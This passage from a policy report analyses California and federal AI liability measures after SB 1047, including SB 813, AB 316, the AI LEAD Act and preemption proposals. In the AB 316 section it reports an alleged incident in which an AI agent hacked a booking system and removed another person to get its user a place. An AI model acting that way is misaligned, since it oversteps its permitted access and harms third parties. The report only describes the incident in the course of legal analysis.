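Trial lawyers opposed the defence. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already give a developer credit for following good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards were bad. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, also opposed SB 813. The Chamber objected to unclear terms such as "heightened care", and both groups worried that the certifying bodies would exclude industry. Since SB 813 offered developers protection from liability, their opposition suggests that liability was not their only objection to state regulation of AI.

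McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. A victim could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This was a large concession, because a victim suing in negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness. The presumption could still have mattered to a victim who relied on section 669 of the Evidence Code, which presumes carelessness from the breach of a statute, because the court would then have had two conflicting presumptions.

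The May 2025 version of the bill still included the presumption, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). It seems the presumption was dropped by January 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) does not list it among the bill's provisions, though that document's cost estimate still refers to it.

### What Newsom signed

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither the defence nor the presumption. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It does not require developers to hire one.

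One sentence about lawsuits remains in SB 813. If a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that the system was audited under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) shows that July amendments added this sentence. It closely resembles a provision of SB 1047 that would have made the quality of a developer's protocol "relevant but not conclusive" to whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

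The sentence, read literally, makes the fact of an audit relevant but does not mention the result. A developer could point to the audit as a sign of care, and a victim would presumably answer with what the auditor found, especially if the developer had ignored a warning. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability, but a victim could still argue that a careful developer would have met it.

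On the same day, Newsom signed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

California could enact SB 1047's duty of care without changing either law, and the two laws might make the duty easier to apply. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory AI audits in California had been the lack of rules on who could conduct them and by what standards. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, before any such rules existed.

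The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have been much less compatible with SB 1047. Its defence applied to claims for injury and property damage, so the Attorney General could probably still have sought a civil penalty or an injunction over a certified model. But the developer could have used the certificate to defend against a claim for the victims' losses, by far the largest amount at stake after a catastrophe.

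### AB 316 and harm by autonomous AI

California changed negligence suits more directly with AB 316, which Newsom signed in October 2025. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI alleged to have caused harm cannot argue in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm", in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored the bill.

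Axios described an incident in which a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. If this happened in California, neither the user nor the developer could escape liability by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

The person harmed would still have to prove negligence. AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it leaves other defences in place. The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the hack, or that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The law also does not define what a developer must do.

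AB 316 also makes little difference when a person misuses a model. In the water utility case, the developer would blame the intruder, not the model, and AB 316 does not address that argument. SB 1047 did, by covering harm that a model had "materially enabled". The two measures would have worked well together, because SB 1047 treated an AI acting with limited human oversight as a possible source of critical harm, and AB 316 would have stopped a developer from using that autonomy as a defense.

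### Bills to limit liability

The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it tends to fail. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's limits is better placed than its developer to catch a mistake in a particular case.

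The RISE Act would not affect liability for most of the catastrophes that concerned SB 1047's supporters, because it covers professionals' use of AI to serve clients, not attacks by terrorists or intruders. The two bills could overlap if, for example, an engineer relied on a covered model's faulty calculations to design a dam, and the dam collapsed. The RISE Act might then bar a claim against a merely careless developer. Outside such cases, a state could still enact SB 1047's duty if the RISE Act became law. Congress does not appear to have acted on the RISE Act.

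In April 2026, Wired reported that SB 3444, an Illinois proposal from that year, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for a critical harm if the developer had published its safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion.

Under those thresholds, a careless developer whose model contributed to $700 million of damage could have been liable for all of it, but would have owed nothing if the damage had reached $2 billion. The bill also had the main flaw of the disclosure laws, because it would have protected a company that published a weak plan and followed it.

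A duty like SB 1047's could hardly have operated in Illinois alongside this shield. The state might still have sought an injunction before any harm occurred, but after a catastrophe the developer would have been liable only if it had acted recklessly or intentionally. SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. The frontier AI law Illinois adopted in 2026 was SB 315.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to Wired, and Anthropic opposed it. In its 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI had argued mainly that the rules should be federal. Its support for two Illinois bills in 2026 shows that it would accept some state regulation, and its support for SB 3444 suggests that it cared more about liability than the letter indicated.

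Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its July 2024 proposal for liability after a catastrophe, but the company had changed its position on enforcement before harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the largest models in a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly committee quoted at length. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards. In 2024, Anthropic had thought the science was too immature for such rules, but had said this might soon change.

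### Bills to extend liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would classify AI systems as products. In a statement, Hawley compared AI systems to a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

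*New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, lists four possible claims against a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General would have four years to sue.

The AI LEAD Act would go further than SB 1047 by letting victims sue under the act itself, while SB 1047 gave that power only to the Attorney General. The AI LEAD Act could also hold a developer strictly liable for a defect, even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. SB 1047 was stricter before harm occurred, because it imposed safety duties from the start of training and let the state enforce them by injunction.

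*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, opposed the bill and argued that it and another by Hawley would set back American AI and the economy. The article also quoted the test for one of the bill's legal claims, a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that is a proximate cause of the harm. This is essentially the negligence standard, so that claim would add less to a developer's exposure than strict liability would.

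The effect on misuse by third parties is uncertain. A court would have to decide whether a criminal's actions broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm, as it would in an ordinary negligence case. Deployers, the businesses that put a model to use, could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without authorisation, but they could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and able to pay. That would leave fewer gaps than SB 1047, under which a company that spent $12 million altering a covered model might have had no duties.

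The AI LEAD Act, which Congress has not passed, would override state law only where the two conflict, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A developer could easily comply with both the act and SB 1047's duty of care, so California could still enact that duty.

Two newer bills address hacking by AI agents. The AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, by Representative Lori Trahan, would let plaintiffs sue the agents' developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a claim would suit a company in Hugging Face's position after the July 2026 break-in. SB 1047 would have given Hugging Face no claim of its own. The basic design of the two bills does not conflict with a state duty of care, although either could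 still gain a preemption clause.

### Federal preemption

A valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. The table lists the main federal proposals since December 2025 and how each would affect a California law that revived SB 1047's duty of care.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Effect on a revived duty of care |
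|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Sets up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and withholds some broadband grants | California could enact it, but might face a federal lawsuit |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Asks Congress for a national standard | None unless Congress adopts it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Bars state laws specifically regulating model development for three years | Would probably block duties before training; unclear for release |
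| Federal Trade Commission statement, proposed July 2026 | Sets out the agency's view that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | A court would have to decide |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Bars some new state obligations on developers | Would block audits and incident reports; unclear for reasonable care |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Creates a federal duty of care and overrides state AI laws | Would probably block it |
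| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's November 2026 revision | Overrides only weaker state laws | Would probably allow it |

The executive order is an instruction to government lawyers, not a federal statute, and does not itself cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no power to cancel one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could still discourage a state from legislating, because defending a lawsuit is expensive and losing federal money is unpopular. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

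The White House framework of March 20 comes closest to the old dispute over misuse by third parties. It recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Whether this would have blocked SB 1047 depends on what the state was punishing. California could argue that it was penalising the developer's own failure to take reasonable care. But the enrolled text allowed most penalties only after harm had occurred, so a developer could reply that there would have been no penalty without the third party's crime. The recommendation would be less likely to block injunctions, since the state could seek one before any crime. Negligence suits by victims might also survive, because compensation is not normally a penalty.

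The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have made companies publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also listed civil penalties and injunctions for noncompliance. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate development, though not deployment, for three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) objected that this division does not work in practice, because the developer does all the core safety work on a model.

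SB 1047 shows how hard it is to separate rules about development from rules about deployment. The bill would have required developers to write a protocol before training, which is plainly a rule about development. Its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk could count as a rule about deployment, but to comply, developers would have had to test and change the model before release.

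The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Under section 9(b), states could not add "new substantive obligations" for developers on three subjects: incident reports, outside audits and the disclosure of risks. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill would leave in place laws that apply to everyone, as well as rules for deployers and users. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so the water utilities should still be able to sue.

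It is harder to tell whether the FRONTIER Act would preempt a duty of care like SB 1047's. That duty applied only to developers of the largest models, so it was not a general law, and a developer would call it a new substantive obligation. California could answer that taking care is different from publishing a plan, hiring an auditor or reporting an incident. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives that answer some support, because it describes the preemption as limited to the functions that the act takes over.

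One of those functions resembles SB 1047's injunctions. If a frontier model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to suspend or restrict it. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the courts. SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to persuade a judge first. The federal penalty for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, none of which would go to victims as compensation. The total would soon exceed anything available under SB 53.

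The September Senate draft was the federal proposal most like SB 1047. It combined a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws. If Congress passed something similar, developers might owe roughly the duty that Newsom vetoed, but California would depend on the federal government to enforce it unless the law gave states a role.

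### The position in December 2026

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which makes broad preemption less likely, although President Trump can veto any bill they pass. Wiener won a House seat in the same election. Crowell & Moring summarised his agenda as including independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them. These requirements would be firmer than those in SB 53.

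Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would survive, and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on December 1 that differing state requirements could burden smaller businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said "three years is a lifetime in AI" in response to proposals for a temporary ban on state laws.

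Trahan's approach would require somebody to decide which laws are more protective, and the answer is not obvious for a duty of care. A state might require reasonable care and let its attorney general sue, but not require audits. Federal law might require audits twice a year without making developers liable for carelessness. The state law would do more for people whom a model had already harmed, while the federal audits might catch a danger earlier. A court that compared the laws as a whole could reasonably favour either. If it compared them duty by duty, the state's duty of care would probably survive, because the federal law would contain nothing stronger of the same kind.
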